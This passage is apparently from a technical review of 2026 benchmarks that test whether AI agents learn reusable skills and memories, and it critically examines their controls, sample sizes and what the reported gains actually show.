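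Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed separates memory and procedural reuse more sharply. With MiniMax-M2.7, the ZeroClaw harness gained 0.29 in memory and lost 0.04 in procedural reuse, while Agent-Zero lost 0.27 in memory and gained 0.11 in procedural reuse. This resembles the evidence from amnesic patients, who sorted strings normally but recognised them poorly, except that here the dissociation runs in both directions.

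The smaller numbers are not very reliable. Xue and colleagues built an improved harness, Hermes+, whose gain in procedural reuse was −0.02 in the main experiment and 0.085 in a follow-up focused on procedures. The difference between its overall gain of 0.15 and plain Hermes's 0.13 is also within the variation between runs.

In many records, Hermes solved the task in the learning episode but left the method in the transcript or spread it over several near-identical notes, so it had no skill file to open in the later episode. An agent can fail this way even if it would have followed a well-kept procedure perfectly. The weak procedural results therefore don't show that models are bad at following procedures.

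Xue and colleagues also check the logs and saved files for evidence that the agent wrote, read and revised its memory as intended, to see how a gain came about. Hermes and another harness, nanobot, both gained 0.13 overall, but Hermes scored 0.64 on this evidence and nanobot 0.57. Most of nanobot's gain came in updating, and it often left no trace of writing something and later reading it. The score reflects only whether the agent's behaviour matched an expected route, and an agent can lose marks for storing a workflow as an ordinary note even if it uses the note well. A stronger test, which they propose for future work, would be to delete or corrupt the note and run the task again.

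### Professional work in five steps

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, has the most realistic tasks of this group. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 task ladders, each with five assignments from one job. In one ladder, the agent does the work of an engineer who maintains an older processor design. It first lists the fixes in newer versions that affect the company's chips. It then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks their security, and writes up the errors for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it passes only if its work meets every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average.

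All seventeen combinations of model and harness went through the ladders in the same order and kept their stores throughout. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, clearing 42% of levels with one submission each. With some feedback and a second try after a failed submission, it cleared 48%. The median improvement from the second try was 5.3 percentage points.

That improvement does not measure the gain from memory, because the agent had memory in both runs. The second run differed in offering feedback and another attempt. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the contribution of knowledge kept across tasks would take a separate comparison in which the harness is reset before each task, but its published results don't include one.

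The steep fall along the ladder also doesn't show that agents fail to build on earlier work. With one submission per level, Opus 5 cleared the first level of 79% of ladders and all five levels of 20%. But an agent that fails a level never sees the later ones, and the benchmark counts those as failures too. Of the levels it reached, Opus 5 passed 62% of second levels, 76% of third, 67% of fourth and 80% of fifth. These rates aren't evidence of learning either, because the ladders on which it got further were probably easier for it. We can infer little about memory from scores on later levels without a run in which the agent starts at the same level with the necessary files but no experience. The benchmark's software allows agents to start partway up a ladder, so this test is possible.

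### Extra text, extra computation and the four levels

Besides lacking the experience stored in memory, a memory-free agent usually reads less text than the same agent with memory, and it uses no computation to write or search notes. The main comparisons in Continual Learning Bench and PAST-Bench don't adjust for these differences. They don't give the memory-free agent an equal amount of unrelated history, or extra steps to match the computation used by the memory system.

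Some results still count against the simplest version of this objection. ACE cost more than three times as much as keeping the full history with the same model and gained less than half as much, so spending more did not in itself produce a gain. Xue and colleagues include control episodes with irrelevant or superficially similar information, and they accept a gain as evidence of learning only if it exceeds what the controls can explain. If any extra text helped, these distractors should help too, although they aren't matched to the real memories in length.

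*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) goes further, with a matched-capacity control for its claim that agents should retrieve skills by type of task instead of from one shared store. It also found that a rule for repairing errors could help when the agent retrieved it only for the tasks it came from, but hurt performance when retrieved for every task. The rule is the same length in both cases, so its length can't explain the difference. Measuring how much an agent gains merely from having more to read would require a separate test, with a padded context or raw trajectories in place of the skills.

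Even a perfectly matched control would not separate the four levels. In the radio environment of Continual Learning Bench, the agent has to report every transmitter in a band, including those currently silent. The score is the overlap between the reported and true channels divided by their union. Suppose there were only three channels, 18, 22 and 20 MHz wide, and the last was silent. An agent that remembered it would score 1, and an agent without memory would score 40/60, or about 0.67. The entire gain of 0.33 would come from value recall. The radio environment is one of the two where the best system learned most clearly.

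Coding tasks raise the same doubt. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness revised itself while working on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. Without a check that its revisions were general, its memory filled up with recipes for particular tasks, including one that named a specific bug in the Django web framework and the wrong approach to fixing it. The paper calls such entries "compact answer keys". An agent with these notes would do better than the same agent without them whenever the same bug or a similar one came up, and a comparison with the memory-free control would correctly show a gain.

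*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) tries to separate the levels within a single task. For each job with tools or documents, it scores whether the agent had the right personal facts, whether it had the right procedure and whether the execution succeeded. These scores can distinguish a forgotten customer number from a forgotten refund procedure, but they can't show whether the agent distilled a procedure or copied an old trajectory, because both contain the right steps.

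## Skill libraries frozen before testing (SkillEvolBench)

SkillEvolBench, from May 2026, compares an agent's skill files with the raw trajectories they came from, and freezes the files before testing. It addresses a question that an earlier study, SkillsBench, left open.

### Skills written before any attempt

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skill files help agents. It collected 87 tasks in eight fields, and each task came with human-written skills. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

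A skill had to cover a class of problems, and automated checks rejected any that contained a task's file names, special numbers or expected output. In one task, agents had to identify which river stations were at risk, given streamflow data. Agents without a skill improvised thresholds and passed 1.9% of the time. They passed 68.5% of the time with a skill that names the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequencies and gives the function calls that fit it. Much of that gain may come from one fact, the name of the distribution, so even a good skill may work partly by value recall.

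On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had agents write the skills. One agent read the task, with instructions not to solve it, and wrote skill files. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those files.

| Pass rate (%) | No skill | Agent-written skill | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
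| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents did worse with agent-written skills than with no skills. In an earlier version of the study, these skills made little difference on average, but the tasks have since changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable.

Part of the drop has little to do with the files' contents, because in ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues audited, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skill. When an agent did use a skill, a mistake in it could determine the result. One skill for calculating the mass of a 3D-scanned object stated that the coordinates were in millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, so the test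 was partly at fault. The clearest success was also poor evidence of skill, because the first agent had worked inside the graded environment. The task was to fix a web page whose layout jumped around, and the agent's file listed the exact components to fix and the identifiers that the checker looks for.

These agents wrote their skills before trying anything, so they had no trajectories or test results to learn from. The low scores in the middle column show that a model can't reliably write down in advance what it will need, but not whether it can do so afterwards. The high scores in the last column also reflect favourable conditions, since every task came with suitable skills and every agent started with an empty memory. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a design that varies both conditions, by making the agent choose from a whole library and by switching its memory on and off, but only the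 design has been published so far.

### One family from first attempt to replay

In *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the agent attempts tasks first and writes skills afterwards. The benchmark has 180 tasks across six environments: debugging code, calling web services, processing data, converting documents, summarising research, and handling email and calendars. Each environment has five families of six tasks, and each family is built around one procedure.

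One family is about fetching every record from a web service that delivers them a page at a time:

| Role | Task | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Export all users | Nothing; the pages have numbers and a fixed size |
| Enriched | Repair the client that reads an event stream | Each page carries a marker for the next, and page sizes vary |
| Variant | Make an order export consistent | New rows arrive while the agent is reading |
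| Context shift | Get the full catalogue | The agent has to discover that there are pages |
| Adversarial | Retrieve all monthly reports | The page count in the first reply can't be trusted |
| Composition | Merge two regional order feeds | The agent also has to retry failed calls, a procedure from another family |

The agent learns from the first three tasks and is tested on the last three. The tasks in this walk-through come from the benchmark, but the agent's behaviour is invented.

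On the canonical task, the agent has no skill for this family. It requests page 1, gets 25 users, and keeps requesting pages until one comes back empty. The harness records the run, and a program shortens the record to about 8,000 tokens by keeping the first eight events, the last twelve, and anything that mentions an error. A verifier then runs visible tests, hidden tests for unusual cases, and checks on how the agent worked, such as whether it hard-coded a constant or skipped a validation step.

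The shortened record and the verifier's report go to the Skill Author, a model call outside the agent's session. It is instructed to write rules that would work on unseen tasks and to leave out the answer to any particular task. It writes a SKILL.md file that tells the agent to request pages in order until one is empty.

On the enriched task, the agent opens this skill, counts upwards from page 1 and fails, because this service has no page numbers. The Skill Author receives both records and adds a rule to follow the marker if the reply contains one. The variant task may lead to a third version of the skill.

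After the agent finishes the fifteen learning tasks in the environment, the harness freezes the library. The agent can open any skill during the fifteen deployment tasks but, unlike in Agent Workflow Memory's online mode, can't add or change one.

In the final stage, replay, the agent repeats the learning tasks with the finished library. The harness then activates a fresh library for the next environment. A higher score on replay means that the library helps with the tasks it came from. Like a gain on AgentCL's second pass, this is weak evidence of a skill, because the file may contain the repair for one of those tasks, regardless of what the instructions forbid.

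All the success rates use one formula. If $B_a$ is 1 when attempt $a$ passes and 0 when it fails, then for a set of attempts $I$

$$\text{SR}(I) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{a \in I} B_a$$

The learning success rate (LSR) covers the first attempts at the 90 learning tasks. The replay success rate (RSR) covers the same 90 tasks with the frozen library. The frozen deployment success rate (ESR) covers the 90 deployment tasks, 30 in each role.

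### What each control removes

SkillEvolBench adds two controls to the memory-free and raw-trajectory ones:

| Control | What the agent has | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | Nothing from earlier tasks | The model could already do the task |
| Raw trajectories | Shortened records of the family's earlier learning tasks | Having the experience in any form would have been enough |
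| Human-written start | A skill with deliberate gaps, which some versions let the Skill Author revise | The difficulty lay in inventing a skill from nothing |
| Skill written without experience | A skill based only on the family's name and description | The model knew the procedure before it tried anything |

Lei and colleagues use two schedules for skills that can change. In one, the Skill Author revises a skill only after a failed attempt. In the other, it reconsiders the skill after every attempt.

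The skill written without experience is a stricter control than it sounds, because its author still sees a description of the task family. For the paging family, that description already includes the instructions to fetch every page in sequence and combine the results, which is most of what the author could learn from the canonical task. A skill that outperforms this control has probably benefited from the attempts.

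### Better on old tasks, worse on new ones

SkillEvolBench tested ten combinations of model and harness. With self-written skills revised after failures, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 48.9% of the replayed tasks, compared with 38.9% without skills. On the deployment tasks, where the skills were frozen, it passed 32.2% with them and 37.8% without. Lei and colleagues interpret such results as local repairs that don't become reusable skills.

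The replay gain is nine tasks out of 90, and the deployment loss is five: two context-shift tasks and three compositions. The reported rates all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 90 or 30, so each appears to come from a single run. If Opus 4.6 failed exactly five more tasks with the skills and solved no new ones, chance alone would still produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time. If it failed eight more and solved three new ones, the evidence that the skills hurt performance would be much weaker.

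Comparisons within one role are even less reliable, because each role has 30 tasks and one task is worth 3.3 points. GPT-5.4's 6.6-point drop on composition, which Lei and colleagues take as a sign that its skills combine badly, is a difference of two tasks. Every condition also scored zero on the five composition tasks about email and scheduling, so the conditions can differ on at most 25 composition tasks.

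Across the ten combinations, replay success rose by an average of 4.0 points with this kind of self-written skill, while deployment success fell by an average of 2.6. Deployment success fell for eight combinations, stayed the same for one and rose for one. Each model wrote its own skills, so a single poor library doesn't explain the drop, although all ten combinations used the same 90 tasks.

| Average deployment success (%) | Context shift | Adversarial | Composition | All |
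|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 38.3 | 43.7 | 22.0 | 34.7 |
| Raw trajectories | 42.4 | 44.7 | 25.7 | 37.6 |
| Self-written, revised after every attempt | 40.7 | 41.0 | 23.7 | 35.1 |
| Self-written, revised after failures | 37.0 | 38.3 | 21.0 | 32.1 |
| Written without experience | 37.0 | 37.7 | 21.7 | 32.1 |
| Human-written, revised after every attempt | 41.0 | 40.7 | 24.7 | 35.5 |
| Human-written, never revised | 38.0 | 39.7 | 19.0 | 32.2 |

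Raw trajectories scored highest, at 37.6%. They beat no memory by 2.9 points and the best skills by 2.1, a difference of only two to three tasks out of 90 for each model. Skills revised after failures scored no better than those written without any experience. Revising after every attempt added 3 points, perhaps because successful attempts also contain something worth recording.

In the adversarial column, every kind of written skill lowered the score, whether a person or a model wrote it and whether or not the writer had any experience with the tasks. Raw trajectories did not lower it. This may be because a written procedure commits the agent to the usual approach. In the monthly-reports task, a skill that tells the agent to read the page count and loop that many times leads it into the trap, while an agent with no instructions might notice that the count had changed. Human-written skills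 similarly lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, sometimes because the skill replaced a simpler approach that the agent would otherwise have taken.

### Does distillation lose information?

Lei and colleagues conclude that turning records into skills loses reusable information. If a skill kept everything reusable in the records, an agent with the skill should do at least as well as one with the records. A one-line rule about markers leaves out the service's actual replies, its field names and the error that revealed the problem, all of which are in a record of the order export. Whole examples also outperformed workflows in Evo-Memory.

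Lei and colleagues tested whether larger skill libraries would help by keeping details that short files might lose. In two extra conditions, every revision had to add or update a script, a reference document or a template next to the main skill file. The libraries grew, but average deployment success was the same as with no skill when the starting skills were human-written, and 1.1 points lower when they were self-written. Without the required additions, both versions had done slightly better than no skill. Results varied by model. Opus 4.6 rose from 37.8% to 40.0% with the larger self-written library, while Gemini 3 Flash, whose library was among the largest, fell from 35.6% without skills to 27.8%. Adding material doesn't help much if the Skill Author can't tell which details will matter later.

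The comparison with raw trajectories is flawed, though, because the two agents differ in more than the form of their experience. The harness gives the raw-trajectory agent the records of the right family's three learning tasks, while the agent with skills has to recognise from a short description that a skill applies and then open it. Recognising this is supposed to be the hard part of context-shift tasks, so providing the right records removes much of the difficulty. Agents in SkillsBench left skill files unopened, which suggests that this difference matters. Composition tasks favour the agent with skills, since it can open files from every family in the environment while the other agent sees records from only one. Raw trajectories still did slightly better on those tasks.

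The raw records and the skills also differ in length. The harness keeps only the first four events, the last eight and any errors in each "raw" record, and removes the model's reasoning. Three of these records can still total about 24,000 tokens, while the Skill Author's instructions recommend keeping the main text of a skill under 5,000. Neither this benchmark nor SkillsBench includes a control with matched length.

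The other explanation is that the test tasks resemble the learning tasks. An agent that can see the order export can reuse much of that work for the catalogue, which is example reuse. If the records helped mainly in this way, they should help least on adversarial tasks, where the obvious solution is wrong. They added about 4 points on context shift and composition and 1 point on adversarial tasks. This fits the explanation, but 4 points is only about one task out of 30 per model.

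Loss of information also can't explain the whole gap between skills and records. The skills written without experience weren't based on a record, so they couldn't have lost information from one, yet they scored the same as the self-written skills revised after failures. Some of the gap probably arises because following a fixed procedure hurts performance on adversarial tasks.

A cleaner experiment would put the skill text straight into one agent's prompt, records of the same length into another's, and both into a third's. It would then test all three on a new family with no learning tasks. If distillation loses useful detail, the agent with records should stay ahead on the familiar families even at equal length. If resemblance explains its lead, the lead should disappear on the new one. (The next section has cases in which distilled knowledge does carry over to different tasks.)

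### Skills on top of a full history

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether writing skills helps an agent that already keeps its history. It has five streams of 100 tasks, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics, each ordered from easy to hard so that earlier tasks might help with later ones. After each task, the agent sees the evaluator's feedback and may create or change skills. The skill library is never frozen, so this is a stream test, and a gain can include adaptation during the test.

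Working through the stream in order beat solving each task from a clean start in 13 of 15 combinations of model and domain, and raised the average reward by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find out what the skills contributed, Guan and colleagues also ran two models on three of the domains with the same history and feedback but no permission to write skills. The average reward was 0.469 with a clean start, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with history and skills. Adding skills to the history therefore left the average almost unchanged. In SkillEvolBench, skills replaced the history instead of being added to it.

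Guan and colleagues do find a benefit on tasks with one exact short answer, where skills scored higher in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. The scores imply 40 such tasks in law, 28 in healthcare and 11 in finance. If those counts are right, skills led by three tasks in one comparison and by a single task in each of the other four. History alone scored higher in five of six comparisons on open-ended tasks, which a model graded against a list of criteria. Skills may make an agent more consistent about format and procedure but worsen its judgement, though the evidence for each effect is weak.

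The size of the gains is a better clue to what the agents learned. Guan and colleagues had a model list the core skills each task needs, then measured what share of those skills had appeared earlier in the stream.

| Domain | Needed skills already met (%) | Average gain over a clean start |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 23.2 | 0.149 |
| Law | 29.8 | 0.058 |
| Finance | 36.6 | 0.076 |
| Mathematics | 41.6 | 0.052 |
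| Office | 46.2 | 0.054 |

Healthcare has the least skill overlap between tasks but by far the largest gain. If reused skills produced the gains, they should be larger where tasks share more skills. GPT-5.3-Codex accounts for a good part of the healthcare gain, going from 9 to 24 correct out of 28 exact-answer questions, and it got the same 24 with history alone. This looks more like learning what form of answer the evaluator accepts, as one small model seems to have done in LifelongAgentBench. Five domains are too few to settle this, and some had more room for improvement than others.

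The number of skills in a library is a poor measure of how much an agent has learned. GPT-4o, the oldest and weakest of the three models, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Guan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o kept saving narrow notes on single tasks without merging them.

### Feedback from a teacher and feedback from oneself

In *SkillLearnBench* (April 2026), Zhong, Lu and colleagues had compared ways of writing a skill. They chose 20 tasks, most adapted from SkillsBench, that an agent usually fails without a skill but can complete with a human-written one. Each task comes in two to six versions with different data or wording, for 100 versions in all. Each method produces a skill from one version of a task, and the same agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempts every version with that skill. Six models took turns writing the skills.

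| How the skill came about | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 10.2 |
| Written in one pass | 30.4 |
| Revised after the writer's own attempt | 31.1 |
| Revised with answers from a teacher | 27.5 |
| Written with Anthropic's Skill Creator process | 27.3 |
| Human-written | 74.5 |

Skills written in one pass, without attempting the task first, tripled the success rate here but lowered it in SkillsBench. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference, because a bad skill can't lower a 10% success rate by much. As in SkillEvolBench, experience added almost nothing. Revising a skill based on the writer's own attempt added less than one point.

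The skills worked about as well on new versions of a task as on the one the writer had seen, so they weren't just stored answers. But the versions differ only in details, such as which court form to fill in or which company's accounts to analyse. The result is good evidence that the skills contain task-specific procedures, but it doesn't test wider transfer. Zhong and colleagues think the main problem is that the skills leave out essential steps. The skills covered around 40% of the key points on average, compared with 93% for the human-written ones.

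In a longer experiment, Zhong and colleagues ran four rounds of revision. With feedback from a teacher, success rose steadily. When the writer reviewed only its own attempts, success rose after the first revision and then fell sharply, while the solving agent's steps drifted away from a correct solution. They conclude that outside feedback produces real improvement and that self-feedback leads to drift.

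The finding is believable, because a writer that misunderstands a task will tend to misjudge its own attempt too. But it rests on one writing model and one category, with three tasks in 17 versions. In the main comparison, which used fewer rounds and all six writers, self-feedback did better than the teacher, leading by 54% to 31% in that same category. The outside feedback was also unusually rich, since the teacher had access to the human-written skill and answered the writer's questions about the task. Some of the improvement may therefore come from human knowledge passed on through the teacher. SkillEvolBench's verifier also gives external feedback, using hidden tests and diagnostics, but it has no reference solution to hint at, and its feedback didn't produce skills that transferred reliably.

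Seeing more examples didn't help the writer either. On the same three tasks, skills that Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one pass succeeded 57% of the time when written from one version, 23% from three, and 28% from five. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the writer, trying to cover every version, left out the specific instructions that had made the single-version skills useful.

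## Tasks and rules that differ from past experience (EvoMemBench, MemTransfer and ReScopeBench)

The skills in SkillLearnBench kept working on new versions of a task, but those versions differed only in details. An experimenter can find where stored experience stops helping by making the test task differ more and more from the learning tasks, as in the successive changes to Ms Okafor's refund. SkillEvolBench roughly followed this design with its deployment roles, but it didn't measure how much each role differed from the learning tasks.

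A test can differ from past experience in two ways. The task may be new while everything in memory remains true, as when a different customer asks for a refund. Or part of the memory may have become false, as when the shop starts giving refunds in credit instead of money. A memory system that performs well on new tasks may perform poorly when a rule changes.

### Learning during the test and learning before it

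*EvoMemBench*, from May 2026, sorts the demands on memory along two axes. One is whether the agent needs something from earlier in the same episode (a single attempt at a task) or from previous episodes. The other is whether it needs knowledge, which helps it work out an answer, or execution experience, which helps it choose its next action. For the refund agent, the four combinations might look like this:

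| | Within one episode | Across episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The customer has just corrected her order number | Damaged kitchenware needs a photograph |
| Execution | The photograph is attached, but the refund hasn't gone out | The steps that got earlier refunds through |

The bottom right cell comes closest to skill reuse, though it covers both copied examples and distilled methods. The designers tested it with thirteen memory systems, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The tasks were tool calls, web searches and the household chores of ALFWorld, which count as "embodied" because the agent acts in a simulated house. Each system kept learning from tasks of one kind during the test. The first three columns below give each family's average rank among sixteen entrants (1 is best). The last column, calculated from the published category scores, gives the share of ALFWorld's 200 tasks solved.

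| Kind of memory | Tool use | Web search | ALFWorld | ALFWorld tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over stored records | 5.4 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 75% |
| General long-term stores of facts and notes | 8.2 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 73% |
| Procedural: workflows, strategies, skills | 9.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 74% |
| None | 13.5 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 67.5% |

*EvoMemBench* concludes that general long-term memory suits web search and procedural memory suits embodied tasks. The second conclusion is weakly supported because it relies on average rank, which ignores the size of each lead and counts a category of 19 tasks as much as one of 46. The three families of memory systems solved nearly the same share of tasks. The best single system on ALFWorld, a set of embodied tasks, was A-MEM, a general store of linked notes, which solved about 82%. Systems within a family also differ more from each other than the families do.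 In web search, for example, the procedural family includes ReasoningBank, at rank 4.5, and SkillWeaver, at 13.5.

The benchmark's paper also reports that memory helps on hard tasks and can hurt on easy ones. On questions about supplied background material, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 52% on the easy third without memory and 50% with the best memory for that third. On the hard third, it scored 0% without memory and 13% with the best memory for that third. But the designers sorted the material into thirds by DeepSeek-V3.2's own scores. If the no-memory scores came from the same run used for sorting, luck would produce part of the pattern, because a model tends to score higher on a second attempt at material it happened to do badly on.

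These systems learned while the test ran, so their ranks are weak evidence of how much a finished memory helps on new tasks. ReasoningBank ranked second overall and solved 76% of the ALFWorld tasks, but it did much worse when Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRIX-2.0*, froze it before testing. They let three memory systems learn from the same 39 ALFWorld tasks, or from 40 tasks in WebShop, a simulated store where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. They then tested the frozen memories on 134 held-out ALFWorld tasks and 140 held-out WebShop tasks, three times each, with GPT-6 Luna as the model.

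| Success on held-out tasks (%), mean ± standard deviation | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 69.4 ± 0.7 | 31.9 ± 1.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 66.9 ± 2.8 | 25.7 ± 3.8 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 73.6 ± 1.9 | 36.0 ± 4.3 |
| MIRIX-2.0 | 76.4 ± 6.2 | 37.4 ± 2.1 |

ReasoningBank scored below the agent with no memory on both ALFWorld and WebShop. The drop on ALFWorld could be chance, but the one on WebShop is harder to attribute to chance. Freezing may not be the only reason these results differ from those in *EvoMemBench*, which used a different model, but that explanation is consistent with the losses on held-out tasks in SeqMem-Eval. Freezing doesn't always hurt, though. Agent Workflow Memory lost points in SeqMem-Eval but gained 4 here, on a much larger set of ALFWorld tasks and with a better model.

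MIRIX-2.0 learns by having a model judge each finished session, using quotes from its transcript, and write down lessons to reuse and mistakes to avoid. A second step turns these into edits to skill files. The gain on WebShop is fairly clear, but the gain on ALFWorld isn't because the three runs varied so much. The ALFWorld runs with the older GPT-5.6 Luna varied even more (a gain of 7.5 points, with a standard deviation of 14).

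The gain was also uneven across ALFWorld's categories. Success rose from 60% to 74% on cleaning and from 48% to 74% on heating, but fell on fetching one object, fetching two, and examining an object under a lamp. Cleaning and heating add a step between finding an object and putting it away, so a stored routine may help most where an agent would otherwise skip that step or get it wrong. Because these are familiar kinds of chore, the result is evidence for task-specific procedures. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain well, since all three memories used at least 50% more tokens than the plain agent on ALFWorld and ReasoningBank still did worse.

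### Moving the starting point

*MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) controls how the remembered attempt relates to the tested one, whereas the preceding experiments used whatever new tasks their datasets contained. Its agent moves one cell at a time through a simulated warehouse of about 16 by 30 metres, looking for items on racks. The model controlling the agent takes both images and text as input, and its weights stay fixed. The 100 cases range from finding one item to visiting several in order and returning to the start. For each case, a planner with a complete map supplied successful demonstrations, so the stored experience comes from an expert rather than from the agent itself.

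In the most informative comparison, the test always started in the same place, and the experimenters varied where the demonstration started. A nearby start was two to four cells away in the same aisle. A distant start was at least six cells away in another aisle, facing a different way, and its route shared at most half of the original route.

| Success (%), by where the demonstration began | Same start | Opposite heading | Nearby | Distant |
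|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record of actions, with selected images | 95 | 83 | 78 | 34 |
| Matching segment: the view most like the current one, and up to six actions that followed it | 100 | 96 | 90 | 43 |
| Summary of item locations, landmarks and routes | 43 | 52 | 47 | 46 |
| General navigation advice | 15 | 10 | 24 | 25 |

With no demonstrations at all, the agent succeeded 15% of the time from this start.

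In the first two rows, the agent reuses an example. From the original start, it can replay the expert's actions. When the experimenters removed the actions from the matching segment, leaving only its images, success fell from 100% to 49%. The summary works largely by value recall, since an item's shelf doesn't depend on where the robot stands. From a distant start, the summary did better than the full record and about as well as the matching segment.

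General advice, such as approaching a target through an accessible aisle, most resembles a transferable skill, and it didn't reliably beat having no memory. The tasks may be an unfair test of such advice, because most of the difficulty is not knowing where things are, and general advice doesn't include locations.

The summary's steadiness is also less impressive than it looks, because it starts from only 43%. The summary is a single document covering all 100 cases, and the agent receives all of it at every step, whereas the matching segment changes with the view. When the test moved to a new start, going from one demonstration per case to four raised the segment method from 52% to 66%. No other method that Tang and colleagues tested with four demonstrations gained more than 1.3 points. A larger collection makes it more likely that some demonstration passes close to the robot's position, so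 the extra examples shorten the distance the agent has to cover by itself but don't show that it can cover a longer one.

Results on tasks that end with a return trip also suggest copying. When the agent had to return to an item it had visited earlier in the task, it succeeded 93% of the time with matching segments and at most 20% with any other memory. When it had to return to its own starting point, it succeeded 22% of the time with matching segments and 10% with no demonstrations. The demonstrations include a path back to the item, but they end at their own starting points, which differ from the agent's.

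These results come from one model in one warehouse, with the model's reasoning switched off and each answer limited to 30 tokens. A model allowed to reason might adapt an old route much better, in which case examples would keep outperforming summaries for longer.

*EvoMemBench* tested larger shifts, between whole environments. It built a memory on one tool-use domain, such as travel booking, then froze it and tested it on another, such as vehicle control. Transfer was mostly positive between tool-use domains but less consistent between ALFWorld task categories, where it was often neutral or negative. The paper's tentative explanation is that tool-use domains share a decision process, while ALFWorld's chores and the conditions for carrying them out differ more. In the tool-use domains, an agent checks the current state, uses one tool's output to choose the next call and verifies the result.

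That may be right, but two more mundane explanations are possible. Tool use had more room for improvement, since DeepSeek-V3.2 without memory solved 45% of the tool tasks and 67.5% of the ALFWorld ones. The designers had also rewritten all the tool tasks in the same way, replacing explicit names with references to earlier turns where the agent could infer them. An agent that learned in one domain to look back for the missing name would do better in all four because it had learned a quirk of the test. Transferring memories between the original tasks could help check this.

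### Sixteen failures and 86 new tasks

The best positive evidence comes from *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (August 2026), which tests a system called Recuris on τ²-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy, and a run succeeds only if the shop's database ends up correct. Of the 114 retail tasks, 16 supplied failures to learn from, 12 were used to check proposed changes, and 86 remained unseen. A separate model reads the failed attempts, identifies which part of the memory was at fault and edits that part. The harness accepts the edit if it repairs the failure without breaking too much else.

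With the starting memory, which contains no learned content, the agent solved 54% of the unseen tasks. Three runs of the learning process produced nine memories, and eight of these raised success by 9 to 17 points, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. Two runs with the identical starting memory had the same average success rate, with an interval of about ±7 points on the difference, so the gains are larger than the noise. But the 17-point gain is the best of nine, and it fell to 9 points after another round of learning in the same run. The study's own figures for its three runs, 9.3, 10.5 and 11.9 points, are a fairer summary.

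In 42% of the retail episodes that called for a change to the database, the original agent made no change. It would agree with the customer on what to do and then stop. An agent might, for example, promise a refund but never call the refund tool. Recuris learned to keep a list of open requests and to close each one only after a tool confirmed it.

An experiment on all 114 retail tasks tested this list and the written skills separately and together. The plain agent solved 58% of the tasks. It solved 60% with the written skills alone, 82% with the list and its checks alone, and 84% with both. Most of the benefit therefore came from a habit that the harness enforces, while the skill files added little detectable benefit.

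The habit of finishing what one has promised is useful in almost any job, so it is a good candidate for a transferable skill. But the 86 tasks involve the same shop, tools and policy as the sixteen. The study built a separate memory for airline booking tasks and didn't try the retail memory on those tasks.

The airline memories had no clear effect on held-out airline tasks. The two runs included only 25 and 29 of these tasks, and the agent already solved 73% and 81% of them. The study's explanation, that few repairable failures were left, is plausible, but samples this small could also hide a moderate gain. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose command-line tasks share no such structure, thirteen runs of the learning process produced no change that the harness accepted.

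The system could still adapt to individual terminal tasks by learning from its failures and trying again. Success rose from 34% with one attempt to 61% with four, but four attempts without learning reached 59%, so nearly all of the gain came from the retries.

### Was the skill ever used?

One of the nine retail memories never reached the agent because the link between them was faulty. The harness records every time it supplies something from a memory, and it supplied nothing from this one on any of the 86 tasks. It supplied something from each of the five other memories with such records on 78 to 86 tasks. The disconnected memory's 3.8-point gain in success, which is within the noise, therefore isn't evidence that the learning process had run out of useful lessons.

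Unless a test counts how often agents invoke a skill, it can't distinguish a useless skill from one that was never opened. SkillsBench had this problem when agents didn't open their skill files. In the airline runs, agents used the memory in 15 of 25 tasks and 13 of 29, so the null result is partly due to the memory not being used. The count also helps avoid crediting a memory with a gain that arose without it.

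A high invocation count is much weaker evidence than a count of zero. In Recuris, the harness inserts the skill when the agent drafts a database change, so the count shows that the text entered the context but not whether the agent followed it. The retail memory with the most recorded invocations, 18.5 per attempt, gained 10.8 points, well short of the best gain.

When agents choose for themselves, opening the right skill matters less than one would expect. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, when Jiang and colleagues enlarged the library from 5 to 100 skills, the share of opened skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, yet success went from 36% to 39%. Agents opened many skills at once, and a related skill could still help a little. Results were similar for matching segments in MemTransfer. Success fell when half the demonstrations came from other tasks. It didn't fall further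 when those tasks were chosen for their similar routes, even though the agent then retrieved a wrong-task segment 67% of the time instead of 46%. A segment about walking down an aisle is useful even if the robot in it was fetching something else.

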